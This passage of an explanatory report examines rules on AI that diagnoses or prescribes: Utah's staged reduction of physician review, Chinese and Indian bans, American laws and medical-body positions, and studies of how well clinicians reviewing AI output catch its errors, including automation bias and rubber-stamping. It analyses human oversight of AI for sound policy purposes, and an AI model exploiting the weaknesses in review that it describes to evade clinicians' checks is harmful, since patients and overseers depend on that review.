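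The software may prescribe only treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe any oral drugs, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must turn away or escalate anyone under 18, anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne.

Physicians' review again decreases in stages, under somewhat tighter rules than Doctronic's:

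| Stage | Review of Nolla's prescriptions |
|---|---|
| One | Two independent Utah physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Two | Physicians review cases weekly, after the prescriptions have gone out |
| Three | Physicians review at least 10% of cases each month, and every case with a reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |

To leave stage one, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians across hundreds of cases, and the software must have excluded every patient it should have. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full prior review.

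In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office says authorised diagnosis involves a clinician "who reviews the work before it changes anyone's care". That is true only of stage one. From stage two, patients will start treatment before any clinician has looked at their case, so Nolla's diagnoses will be autonomous.

### What else looks like acne

The drugs are fairly safe, which is the best argument for the pilot. If the patient does have acne, the wrong cream usually means irritated skin and a few lost weeks. But several other conditions also cause spots:

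| Condition | What may distinguish it | If the patient gets acne treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Rosacea | Flushing and redness, without blackheads | Azelaic acid may help, but tretinoin can irritate the skin |
| Rash around the mouth (perioral dermatitis) | Small bumps, often after using a steroid cream | The rash may get worse, and the patient may keep using the steroid |
| Yeast infection of the hair follicles | Itchy, uniform bumps on the forehead or chest | An antibiotic such as clindamycin can make it worse |
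| Hidradenitis suppurativa | Painful lumps in the armpits or groin | Scarring continues without proper treatment |
| Polycystic ovary syndrome | Real acne, with irregular periods or extra hair | The skin may improve while the hormonal disorder goes unnoticed |
| Basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer | One "pimple" that bleeds or doesn't heal | The cancer keeps growing |

A wrong diagnosis can therefore do harm even when the drugs are harmless. By treating a spot as acne, the software in effect rules out everything else in the table, and the patient has less reason to see a doctor. For the conditions in the last two rows, most of the harm comes from the delay. Polycystic ovary syndrome is especially awkward because the software would be right about the acne but could still miss the syndrome causing it.

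Excluding minors protects them from unsuitable treatment, but they are also the patients whose spots are most likely to be ordinary acne. Rosacea and skin cancer are more common in adults, particularly older ones, so an upper age limit might prevent more wrong diagnoses than the lower limit does.

The 95% agreement rate may not reveal these mistakes. If it compares only prescriptions, a physician who suspects rosacea and software that diagnoses acne would count as agreeing when both choose azelaic acid. Doctronic's software, for instance, matched clinicians far more often on treatment than on diagnosis. Physicians who look at the same photographs may also miss the same signs. Nolla should record the physicians' diagnoses separately from their choice of drug and, for a sample of patients, compare the software's answer with a dermatologist's in-person examination.

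Acne treatments usually take two to three months to work, so the service could ask every patient for new photographs after 12 weeks and send anyone who hasn't improved to a physician. This would catch more missed diagnoses than monitoring for adverse events, because a patient whose skin cancer has gone unrecognised has nothing to report. A single spot that bleeds or won't heal should go to a clinician at the start, since treating it as acne would delay the biopsy.

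## Rules that forbid AI from diagnosing or prescribing

China and India have for years forbidden software to prescribe any drug to telemedicine patients, from an acne cream to a blood thinner, while Utah is reducing physicians' review in stages. Unlike the risk classes for medical devices, these bans do not vary with the harm an error could do. American medical organisations also want firm limits, but some legislators and researchers would rather grant AI a doctor's authority if it performs well enough.

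### China's ban on AI prescriptions

Chinese regulators were responding to an abuse in which some patients chose a drug first and then received a prescription to match it, sometimes with the help of AI software. The country had more than 1,700 internet hospitals by the end of 2021, according to the newspaper report *Detailed Rules for Supervising Internet Diagnosis and Treatment Released* (2022).

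Three articles matter most in the National Health Commission's *Detailed Rules for the Supervision of Internet Diagnosis and Treatment (Trial)* (2022), which took effect on 8 February 2022:

- Article 13 requires doctors to verify their identity before they see a patient online. AI software may not impersonate them or take their place in providing diagnosis and treatment.
- Article 18 limits online care to follow-up visits. Patients must show records with a clear diagnosis. If the illness has changed, or the doctor judges that this is a first visit, the doctor must stop at once and direct the patient to a physical clinic or hospital.
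- Article 21 requires the treating doctor to issue each prescription personally, and strictly forbids the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

Because doctors are not allowed to make a first diagnosis online, the ban on AI mainly affects treatment for illnesses that a doctor has already diagnosed, including prescription renewals like those that Doctronic's software handles in Utah. Article 21 may also forbid more than autonomous prescribing. A strict reading could rule out even level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, because the software generates the prescription that the doctor approves.

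Shu Ting, one of the rules' main drafters, argued in Yao's report for the Chinese newspaper Health News that a new technology is no reason to break the profession's norms. The rules still allow AI in supervision and encourage provinces to use it to check whether online treatment is reasonable.

Provinces write their own versions of the national rules, such as Fujian's *Implementing Measures for the Supervision of Internet Diagnosis and Treatment (Trial)* (2024). Beijing's health authorities proposed the same ban on AI prescriptions in a draft, according to *Beijing to ban AI-generated online medical prescriptions* (Liang, 2023). Hunan repeated the ban in February 2025, when health-care providers were rushing to adopt generative AI, according to *Officials in China’s Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (Radio Free Asia, 2025).

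It is unclear how strictly the ban is enforced. Provinces may have repeated it because clinics were ignoring it, or they may only have been copying the national text. The rules set no penalties and refer violations to existing laws, such as the law on physicians. Inspectors have evidence to use, because clinics must keep online conversations and recordings for at least three years and give the provincial monitoring system access to their data.

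### India's ban on AI counselling

Under the Medical Council of India's *Telemedicine Practice Guidelines* (25 March 2020), AI platforms "are not allowed to counsel the patients or prescribe any medicines". AI may help a doctor evaluate, diagnose and manage a patient, but the doctor must deliver the final prescription or advice directly to the patient. The regulator can blacklist a platform that breaks the rules, after which no doctor may use it for telemedicine.

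The guidelines define counselling broadly enough to include dietary restrictions and advice on which tests to have before the next visit. They don't specify whether software may tell a parent to take a child to hospital. A cautious company might conclude that this is forbidden and leave out escalation altogether.

For human doctors, the same guidelines do vary with risk:

| Drugs | When a doctor may prescribe them remotely |
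|---|---|
| Paracetamol, oral rehydration salts | In any consultation |
| Antifungal cream, eye drops for conjunctivitis | In a first consultation, but only by video |
| Refills for high blood pressure, diabetes or asthma | In a follow-up |
| An additional drug for one of these illnesses | In a follow-up |
| Morphine and other restricted drugs | Never |

The Council could have used a similar scale for AI. It had little reason to in March 2020, when no software could hold a reliable medical conversation, but that is now a much weaker reason for not using one.

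India's National Medical Commission replaced the Council later in 2020. It issued new rules of professional conduct in August 2023 but suspended them the same month, so the 2020 guidelines stayed in place. As in China, there is little public evidence of enforcement against AI.

Neither China's rules nor India's clearly cover a general chatbot that doesn't involve doctors. China's apply to medical institutions, and India's section on AI applies to platforms that connect patients with doctors. The bans therefore apply most clearly to the services that could most easily bring in a clinician.

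### American state laws

Every American state forbids practising medicine without a licence. This works as a default ban on AI that diagnoses or prescribes alone, which is why Utah had to promise not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice. Newer state laws deal with AI by name, but most are narrower than the Asian bans:

| Law | What it does | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (August 2025) | Forbids AI to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy; a licensed professional must approve any treatment plan it drafts | Mental health |
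| Nevada, Assembly Bill 406 (July 2025) | Forbids companies to offer AI programmed to do the work of a mental health professional | Mental health |
| Texas, Senate Bill 1188 (September 2025) | Lets clinicians use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell the patient | All of medicine |
| California, Assembly Bill 489 (January 2026) | Forbids AI to use titles or wording that imply a health-care licence | All health professions |

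Illinois can fine violators up to $10,000 and Nevada up to $15,000. Only the Texas law deals directly with diagnosis outside mental health, and it regulates clinicians who use AI, not AI that works without them. The main legal risk for a company whose app tells parents that a fever is viral would therefore come from the old licensing laws, which were not written with software in mind.

Bressman, who criticized Utah's pilot, told Penn LDI, a University of Pennsylvania health policy institute, that federal inaction had led to "an emerging patchwork of state-level policies". A December 2025 executive order aims to remove state AI laws that obstruct national policy, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order.

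### What American medical organisations want

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. In March one of its members had proposed a similar resolution, AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), which called for model laws to prevent AI from replacing a physician in prescribing or managing care, and to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling licences for AI "providers". In June the AMA had already decided that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. According to Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, its policies also oppose using autonomous or semi-autonomous systems to replace a physician's review.

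The AMA represents doctors, who could lose work to AI, and its policies are not law. They are also less absolute than they sound. An older policy, reprinted with the March resolution, calls for a qualified human to be involved in medical decisions "with few exceptions", and for a physician's judgement earlier in a patient's care as the potential harm grows. In October the AMA published a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with several steps. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) gives the framework's main principle in its title. The framework is compatible with the resolution because a medical licence covers the whole of medicine, and software that could never hold one might still earn authority over a single task.

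The FSMB represents the state boards that license and discipline doctors. In 2024 it said that boards cannot regulate AI directly but can hold clinicians responsible for how they use it, according to TechTarget. If software acts without a clinician, the board may have nobody to discipline. The FSMB later asked a working group to examine AI that performs medical functions with little or no direct physician supervision.

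In December 2026 the federation of medical boards called for tighter oversight and accountability for AI that diagnoses conditions or renews prescriptions, according to *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026). It wants such systems to meet standards like those for doctors. State boards still have to adopt the recommendations. If they do, the rules will be closer to a demanding entry requirement for companies than to a ban.

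### The case for a flat rule

In July 2026, Public Citizen and ten other organisations wrote to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), asking that every diagnosis, treatment recommendation and prescription remain attributable to a licensed clinician who has meaningfully reviewed the patient's circumstances.

The main concern behind these rules is accountability. Software holds no licence and has no professional duties, so when it harms a patient, it may be unclear who is responsible. Clinicians remain liable, while companies protect themselves by contract and patients struggle to get the records they need. Doctronic's original $200 cap on damages shows that this concern is realistic. But legislators could also address it by requiring companies to carry insurance and keep records, without forbidding the software.

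The groups also argue that whoever makes medical decisions needs training, a licence and continuing supervision. *American Medical Association Promotes New Medical AI Policy* (Kang, 2026) gives an example from the AMA's June debate of what can go wrong otherwise. An AI system had mistaken a patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. A normal haemoglobin of 14 grams per decilitre would look like an HbA1c of 14%, a sign of severe diabetes. A doctor would probably notice that the result didn't fit the patient.

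A flat ban is also easier to enforce than a rule that depends on risk. An inspector can check whether a doctor issued a prescription without deciding how dangerous the drug is or how accurate the software was, and a company can't escape the ban by relabelling a diagnosis as triage. However, the inspector sees only who signed, so a doctor who approves a hundred AI prescriptions an hour still formally complies.

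Finally, the groups fear that temporary oversight will be gradually reduced, as Utah's phases are designed to allow, and that autonomous AI will become normal practice before independent evidence is available. Whether reducing oversight is harmful depends on what a programme must prove before each step, and Doctronic's agreement did not set a minimum standard for passing.

The letter warns that busy physicians may rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. If they do, the physician approval the letter calls for protects patients less than it seems to. The groups therefore want boards to demand records of when clinicians override or reject AI outputs.

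### The case against a flat rule

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and other researchers argued in the medical journal JAMA that keeping doctors involved may lead to worse outcomes. According to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), they say that generative AI rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some real-world tasks by 2030.

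Emanuel and his co-authors add that doctors who rely on AI may lose their skills. Public Citizen's coalition cites the same risk but concludes the opposite, that medicine should rely less on AI. This risk is a better argument for doctors to practice regularly without the software than for either position.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that few people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department, and that merely performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. On that view, the American eye test might fall outside a ban. But if reading a retina for disease isn't practicing medicine, then medicine is harder to define than supporters of a flat ban suggest.

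The argument from access is stronger than the comparison with doctors because it only requires AI to be better than having no clinician. Chen and Wang (2024) note in *Innovation in artificial intelligence medical regulatory and governance* that most regulators treat medical AI as assistive, so a doctor must sign off on each result. Their counterexample is tuberculosis, for which the World Health Organization has recommended independent use of AI. Since 2021 it has accepted software in place of a human reader for screening chest X-rays in people aged 15 and over. Radiologists are scarce in many places where the disease is common, so a flat ban would leave some X-rays unread. A laboratory test can confirm a positive result.

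Kang reports that some doctors fear poor communities will get only algorithms while everyone else sees a physician. Public Citizen's coalition accepts that staff shortages are serious but denies that they justify weaker safeguards. These concerns are a good reason to stop a health system from replacing a rural clinic with an app. They have much less force where patients have no clinic, or when the clinic is closed.

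Delay is a harm too, and a flat rule never counts it, even when software has recognised possible sepsis.

### Licensing AI instead of banning it

Several proposals would give AI legal authority to act. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let AI prescribe drugs as a practitioner if the FDA has authorised the system and the state allows it. David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, after an earlier version had lapsed. It will also lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas, has written a model bill for an autonomous AI provider, but the bill has no legal force unless a legislature adopts it.

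Other proposals are modeled on how doctors qualify. According to Owens, the FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 on assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed. Slides from the State of Utah describe a licensure model with a defined scope, a competence test and supervised deployment. Liu and Liu would record what each system may do and under what conditions, and require evidence from the place where it will be used. If the conditions no longer hold, the system would lose some or all of its authority. They also stress that more autonomy is optional and software may reasonably stay at A1 or A2.

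An exam alone would not be enough to license AI, since exam scores did not predict how well people fared with the models in Bean's experiment. Examiners can infer a good deal about a doctor from a sample of questions because the doctor has also spent years treating patients under supervision, but software that can grade retinopathy may be unable to assess a fever. It is therefore safer to authorise AI for one task, with evidence from real patients, than to give it a general licence. The AMA's policy against licensing AI as a physician would not rule out this limited authority.

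### A rural caller at night

Suppose the feverish two-year-old lives 90 minutes from the nearest hospital. Her mother opens a telemedicine app at 11pm, and no clinician can call back until 5am.

Under the Chinese rules, even a doctor who answered would have to stop the visit and send the family to a clinic, because a new fever needs a first diagnosis. That protects a child with meningitis if the family makes the trip, but it also sends families whose children don't have meningitis to the clinic. India's guidelines let a doctor use "best judgement" in an emergency when no other care is available. They contain no such exception for software, so the app could perhaps display a general list of warning signs but not apply it to this child.

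In the meningitis example of 100,000 feverish callers, software at the moderate setting recognises 18 of the 20 who are ill. A twelve-hour delay adds about 35 percentage points to the risk of death. If that added risk builds up evenly, a six-hour delay adds about 18 points. Suppose also that callers follow the advice they get, and that families whom the software wrongly reassures seek help after twelve hours.

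| Rule | Ill callers delayed | Extra deaths | Calls by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits for a clinician | 20, by six hours | 3.5 | 100,000 |
| Software may send callers to hospital; the rest wait for a clinician | 2, by six hours | 0.35 | About 95,000 |
| Software may also tell callers to stay at home | 2, by twelve hours | 0.7 | None |

The deaths are rough estimates, and some worried parents would drive to hospital without waiting for anyone. Still, letting software send callers to hospital prevents nine-tenths of the deaths caused by waiting. If it can also reassure the other callers, clinicians make many fewer calls, but the remaining deaths double. Clinicians could avoid most of those calls anyway by phoning only the callers with intermediate scores, as in the meningitis example.

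For this child, a flat ban does harm almost entirely by forbidding escalation. A ban on prescribing does her little harm, since her mother can buy paracetamol without a prescription and the app shouldn't be giving her antibiotics anyway. A ban on ruling out meningitis harms the family only by giving them a worried night, provided the app can tell them which changes mean they should leave for the hospital at once.

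## Does clinician review catch the errors?

Every rule that requires a clinician's review relies on the clinician to notice when the software is wrong. In the example of the 10,000 biopsies, readers who deferred to the software left ten times as many false cancer diagnoses in place as careful readers did. Reviewers can also do harm by replacing a correct answer with a worse one. Experiments with clinicians show both kinds of mistake.

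### Two sets of mistakes in urgent care

Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, offers virtual urgent care with software from K Health. Patients answer about 25 questions in a five-minute chat. The software combines their answers with their medical records and gives the physician a ranked list of diagnoses, with suggested drugs, tests and referrals. The physician then sees the patient by video and decides.

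Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, compared the software's recommendations with the physicians' decisions in 461 visits by adults. They chose types of symptoms, mostly respiratory and urinary, for which earlier research had found the software accurate. The software and the physician agreed fully in 57% of visits. Four experienced physicians rated all the disagreements and a sample of the agreements:

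| Rating | Software | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The published ratings also show how far the mistakes overlapped. If "optimal" and "reasonable" count as acceptable and the other two ratings as poor, the visits divide roughly like this:

| | Physician acceptable | Physician poor |
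|---|---|---|
| Software acceptable | 327 | 70 |
| Software poor | 38 | 25 |

Always picking the better of the two answers would have led to a poor decision in only 25 visits, compared with 63 for the software and 95 for the physicians, which is a strong argument for using both. But a physician who simply replaced the software's answer with her own would have corrected 38 poor recommendations and replaced 70 acceptable ones with poor decisions. The worst mistakes also overlapped more often. In about 8 of the 13 visits where the software's recommendation was potentially harmful, the physician's decision was too, although these estimates rest on very few cases.

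The physicians and the software made different mistakes, partly because they had different information. Physicians noticed when patients changed their story between the chat and the video call, and they could see signs such as thrush in the mouth. The software followed guidelines more closely and ordered necessary tests more often, but it overlooked a history of heart failure in a patient who coughed at night and was breathless lying down. Some physicians overlooked breathlessness in patients with respiratory infections.

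The study doesn't show whether the physicians caught the software's errors, because they had to scroll down to see its recommendations and nobody knows how often they did. The ratings may also favour the software, because K Health paid for the study, its employees helped rate the recommendations, and the raters knew which ones came from the software. The raters read transcripts instead of watching the videos, and nobody checked what happened to the patients afterwards.

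The software withheld its recommendations in another 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, because the patient's chance of needing an emergency department was intermediate. It suggested only that the physician consider sending the patient there. Zeltzer and colleagues left these visits out of the comparison, so their results don't cover the borderline cases, where a mistake about urgency is most likely.

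### Approving a plan that AI has drafted

Google researchers have designed a review step that a physician can't skip. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE that interviews the patient but gives no individual medical advice. A second program checks each reply and removes any such advice. AMIE then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and a plan.

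A primary care physician reads the case later, on a screen that shows the full transcript beside the note and the message. The physician can edit the note and the message, and then either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. This is prior review, but the physician doesn't have to be present for the interview.

In the experiment, actors played patients in 60 scenarios and talked by text with AMIE, physicians with less than five years of independent practice, or nurse practitioners and physician assistants. None of these interviewers was allowed to give advice, and more experienced physicians reviewed their cases. Independent physicians rated AMIE's interviews, notes and proposed plans higher than those of both human groups on most measures. The decisions made after review were also better for AMIE's cases. Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took less time than a full consultation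 had in earlier research.

The comparison put the human groups at a disadvantage because they don't normally interview patients without advising them, and the researchers say it probably underestimates clinicians. It also scored the decision that AMIE and the reviewer reached together. A good draft from AMIE can score well even if the reviewer is inattentive, so the overall result doesn't show how often the reviewer would stop a dangerous plan.

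One of AMIE's notes proposed next steps but did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. A clinician reviewing the note would have to notice this omission, which is harder than spotting a wrong recommendation because there is nothing on the screen to disagree with.

The 2026 study of AMIE with real patients adds little evidence about supervision, since the supervisors had no dangerous conversation to interrupt.

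Another flaw in the design is that Vedadi and colleagues count referrals as individual medical advice. A telemedicine service that copied their rule would need to make an exception for escalating urgent cases.

### Wrong advice, given on purpose

The most direct way to test reviewers is to give them wrong advice and see whether they follow it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this kind in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to check its output. Each worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received only correct recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

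The group with correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). Because the second group's advice was wrong in only half the cases, the loss in those cases was probably about twice as large. Not all of this loss was automation bias, because the first group also had the help of correct advice on those same cases. A third group without any AI would have separated the two effects. Still, the training clearly did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice.

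Clinicians who decide before they see the AI's answer seem to resist bad advice better. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, ear specialists and trainees diagnosed images from inside the ear, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. This is what they did next:

| | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
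|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 379 | 16 |
| Rejected it | 33 | 71 |

The AI was wrong in at least 49 of these disagreements. The clinicians followed it in 16 of those, or at most a third. When it was right, they followed it at least 84% of the time, so they could tell good advice from bad to a useful degree. Professors accepted the AI's answer in 66% of their disagreements with it, and junior residents in 80%.

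But clinicians who rejected the AI's answer were themselves wrong in 71 of 104 cases, so a rejection is better treated as a reason to re-examine the image than as a final decision. The 499 disagreements also exclude every image that the clinician and the AI misread in the same way, which nobody would have a reason to recheck.

For the same reason, a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They could see the list, so it may have influenced some of their choices. The review also covers a randomised telehealth trial in which AI helped 121 clinicians assess sore throats. The AI's advice was meant to be correct, so the trial can't show how the clinicians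 would have responded to a mistake.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A clinician who reviews AI every day may gradually get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. They looked only at examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

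In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% after. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed about one in five of the patients with adenomas they would previously have identified. The doctors were experienced, and the drop took only months.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the workload or the kind of patient examined without AI. It also concerns spotting things on a moving image, and no comparable study has followed physicians who review drafted diagnoses in telemedicine. But the result is worrying enough that a service should have its reviewers work some cases without AI and track how they do.

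Newer doctors may never acquire the skill at all. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* points out that clinicians learn on simple cases before they move on to hard ones. A service would hand those simple cases to software first. Clinicians who then see mostly abnormal results may also lose their sense of what is normal and overdiagnose.

### When the reviewer knows less than the AI

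Review makes least sense if the software is much better than the person checking it. In October 2026 Microsoft's researchers published their strongest evidence for such a system in the journal Science. Their diagnostic orchestrator simulates a panel of doctors. It decides what to ask and which tests to order, and revises its diagnosis as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores:

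| Cases | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 22% unaided, 36% with textbooks and online references |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

Other systems have beaten physicians by smaller margins. An OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

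Suppose one of the physicians with references reviewed 1,000 of Microsoft's complex cases. The AI would get 170 wrong. If she rejected half of those wrong answers and found the right diagnosis in 36% of the cases she rejected, she would correct about 31 errors. She would introduce just as many if she also replaced 6% of the AI's correct answers with her own diagnoses. A reviewer this much less accurate than the AI should rarely replace its diagnosis with her own. She could instead order another test or ask a specialist, which would correct some errors without introducing as many new ones.

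The test was much easier for the AI than a telemedicine visit would be. In its simulated cases, the AI could get information by asking for it, whereas many participants in Bean's experiment never mentioned key symptoms. The physicians worked alone, without the specialists they would normally consult on a baffling case. The journal's cases also all involve an illness, so they can't show how often the system would tell a healthy person that she is ill, or how often it would recognise the one dangerous fever among thousands of harmless ones.

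The researchers also did not measure whether patients did better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has not given a start date. Patients will use the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones.

Even so, the results suggest that a generalist's sign-off does not always add safety. On hard diagnoses, the reviewer contributes most when she has something the AI lacks, such as a view of the patient.

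### Letting AI decide some of the cases

If careful review takes time and hurried review does little, a service could reserve its clinicians for the cases where they help most. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, by researchers at the University of York and their colleagues, describes a way to do this using fixed criteria that assign each case to one of three routes: the AI decides alone, a clinician decides alone, or a clinician decides with access to the AI's prediction.

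Developers and clinicians first define what the software may handle. They then consider the AI's confidence, the patient's history, how much harm a wrong answer could do, and the known weaknesses of both the software and the clinicians. The researchers think this approach suits laboratory images better than intensive care, where a patient's condition can change from hour to hour.

Their example is COBIx, software that reads biopsies from the large bowel. Between 30% and 40% of such biopsies are normal. The criteria would work like this:

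| Biopsy | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Blurred, or containing the wrong tissue | Pathologist alone |
| From a transplant patient who may have a complication the software never learned | Pathologist alone |
| Software not confident | Pathologist, who may ask to see the prediction |
| Confidently abnormal | Pathologist with the prediction |
| Confidently normal, but the bowel looked abnormal during the examination | Pathologist |
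| Confidently normal, and the bowel looked normal | AI alone |

The last two rows show a clever safeguard. The software can clear a patient only when its reading of the biopsy agrees with what the doctor saw in the bowel while taking it. A fever app has no second source of evidence unless someone examines the child.

To decide what counts as "confident", developers first calibrate the software's scores, so that predictions with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. They then run it on biopsies with known diagnoses and see how many mistakes it would make above each possible threshold. The numbers below are invented, for 10,000 biopsies of which 4,000 are normal:

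| Minimum score | Reported by AI alone | Of these, abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,200 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 2,400 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 3,600 | 69 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.999 to 0.99 saves pathologists from reviewing another 1,200 biopsies, or 200 hours of work at ten minutes each, but misses 8 more patients, which is 25 hours saved for each additional patient missed. Lowering it again to 0.90 saves another 200 hours but misses 60 more patients, or about three hours for each. If the 8 missed patients had harmless polyps, 0.99 might be acceptable. If any of them could have cancer, it is well worth spending 25 hours to find one, so the threshold should stay at 0.999 or the AI should not report alone.

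The threshold's reliability depends on the data behind it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared biopsies is abnormal, developers need about 3,000 cleared biopsies with no misses. Neural networks also tend to be overconfident, especially on cases unlike those they were trained on, so the proposal doesn't rely on the score alone. The criteria need rechecking after every software update.

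No trial has tested COBIx in this arrangement. Two of the paper's authors co-founded Histofy, a pathology AI company. The researchers also warn that the savings may be smaller than they look. Normal biopsies are the quickest to read, so software that handles a third of the cases may remove much less than a third of the work.

### Signing off a queue

Judging whether a recommendation is right can take as long as seeing the patient. The raters in the K Health study spent about 20 minutes on each case, slightly longer than the average visit. Even then, 114 of the 199 disagreements needed a third rater. A physician who signs off a hundred cases an hour has 36 seconds for each, which is enough to check that a dose looks normal but not to notice that a relevant question was never asked. Some decisions, such as renewing an antihistamine, need far less than 20 minutes, but a service should base the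 review time on the decision rather than the length of the queue.

The reviewer also needs the original material, such as the transcript or recording and the patient's records. A summary written by the AI leaves out whatever the AI overlooked, so a reviewer who reads only the summary will usually miss it too. AMIE's screen includes the transcript for this reason. The doctor who phoned about William Mead had neither the recording of the earlier call nor the boy's records.

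The clinician should form her own opinion before she sees the AI's, as the ear doctors did. This takes time and removes some of the help a draft provides, so it makes most sense for decisions where errors are serious. For a rule-out in a feverish child, the software could first show the mother's answers, record the clinician's view of how urgent the case is, and then show its own. A disagreement would lead to a call or an examination.

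Review can catch errors only if the clinician is realistically able to reject the AI's recommendation. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes simulated consultations in which clinicians used various forms of AI support to decide whether to start a patient on insulin or whether to advise a caesarean. Both the clinicians and the actors who played the patients were uneasy about what would happen when the clinician and the AI disagreed, and both groups expected the clinician to be liable in any case. Lawton and colleagues warn that companies may use the clinician who makes the final decision as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for faults she couldn't have detected. She will also have a good reason to approve the software's recommendation if overruling it takes a written justification and approving it takes one click.

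A service has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Agreement rates like those from Utah's pilots aren't enough, since a reviewer who approves everything agrees with the AI 100% of the time. A better method is to add cases with known errors to the queue, as airport security does with images of fake weapons. The errors should include missing advice as well as wrong drugs. With 50 such cases, a reviewer who catches 95% of errors would find about 47 or 48, and one who catches half would find about 25. The service must intercept any test case before it reaches a pharmacy or a patient.

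Few services could review every case this way, and spreading the same hours across every case is often worse than concentrating them on fewer. Suppose a physician has ten hours for 1,000 cases, of which 20 contain an error. At 36 seconds a case, she might catch 30% of the errors, or 6. If delegation criteria picked out 100 cases that contained 15 of the errors, she could spend six minutes on each case and might catch 90% of those errors, or 13 or 14. The other five errors would reach patients unreviewed, which is tolerable for low-risk decisions such as prescribing acne cream but not when a child may have meningitis.
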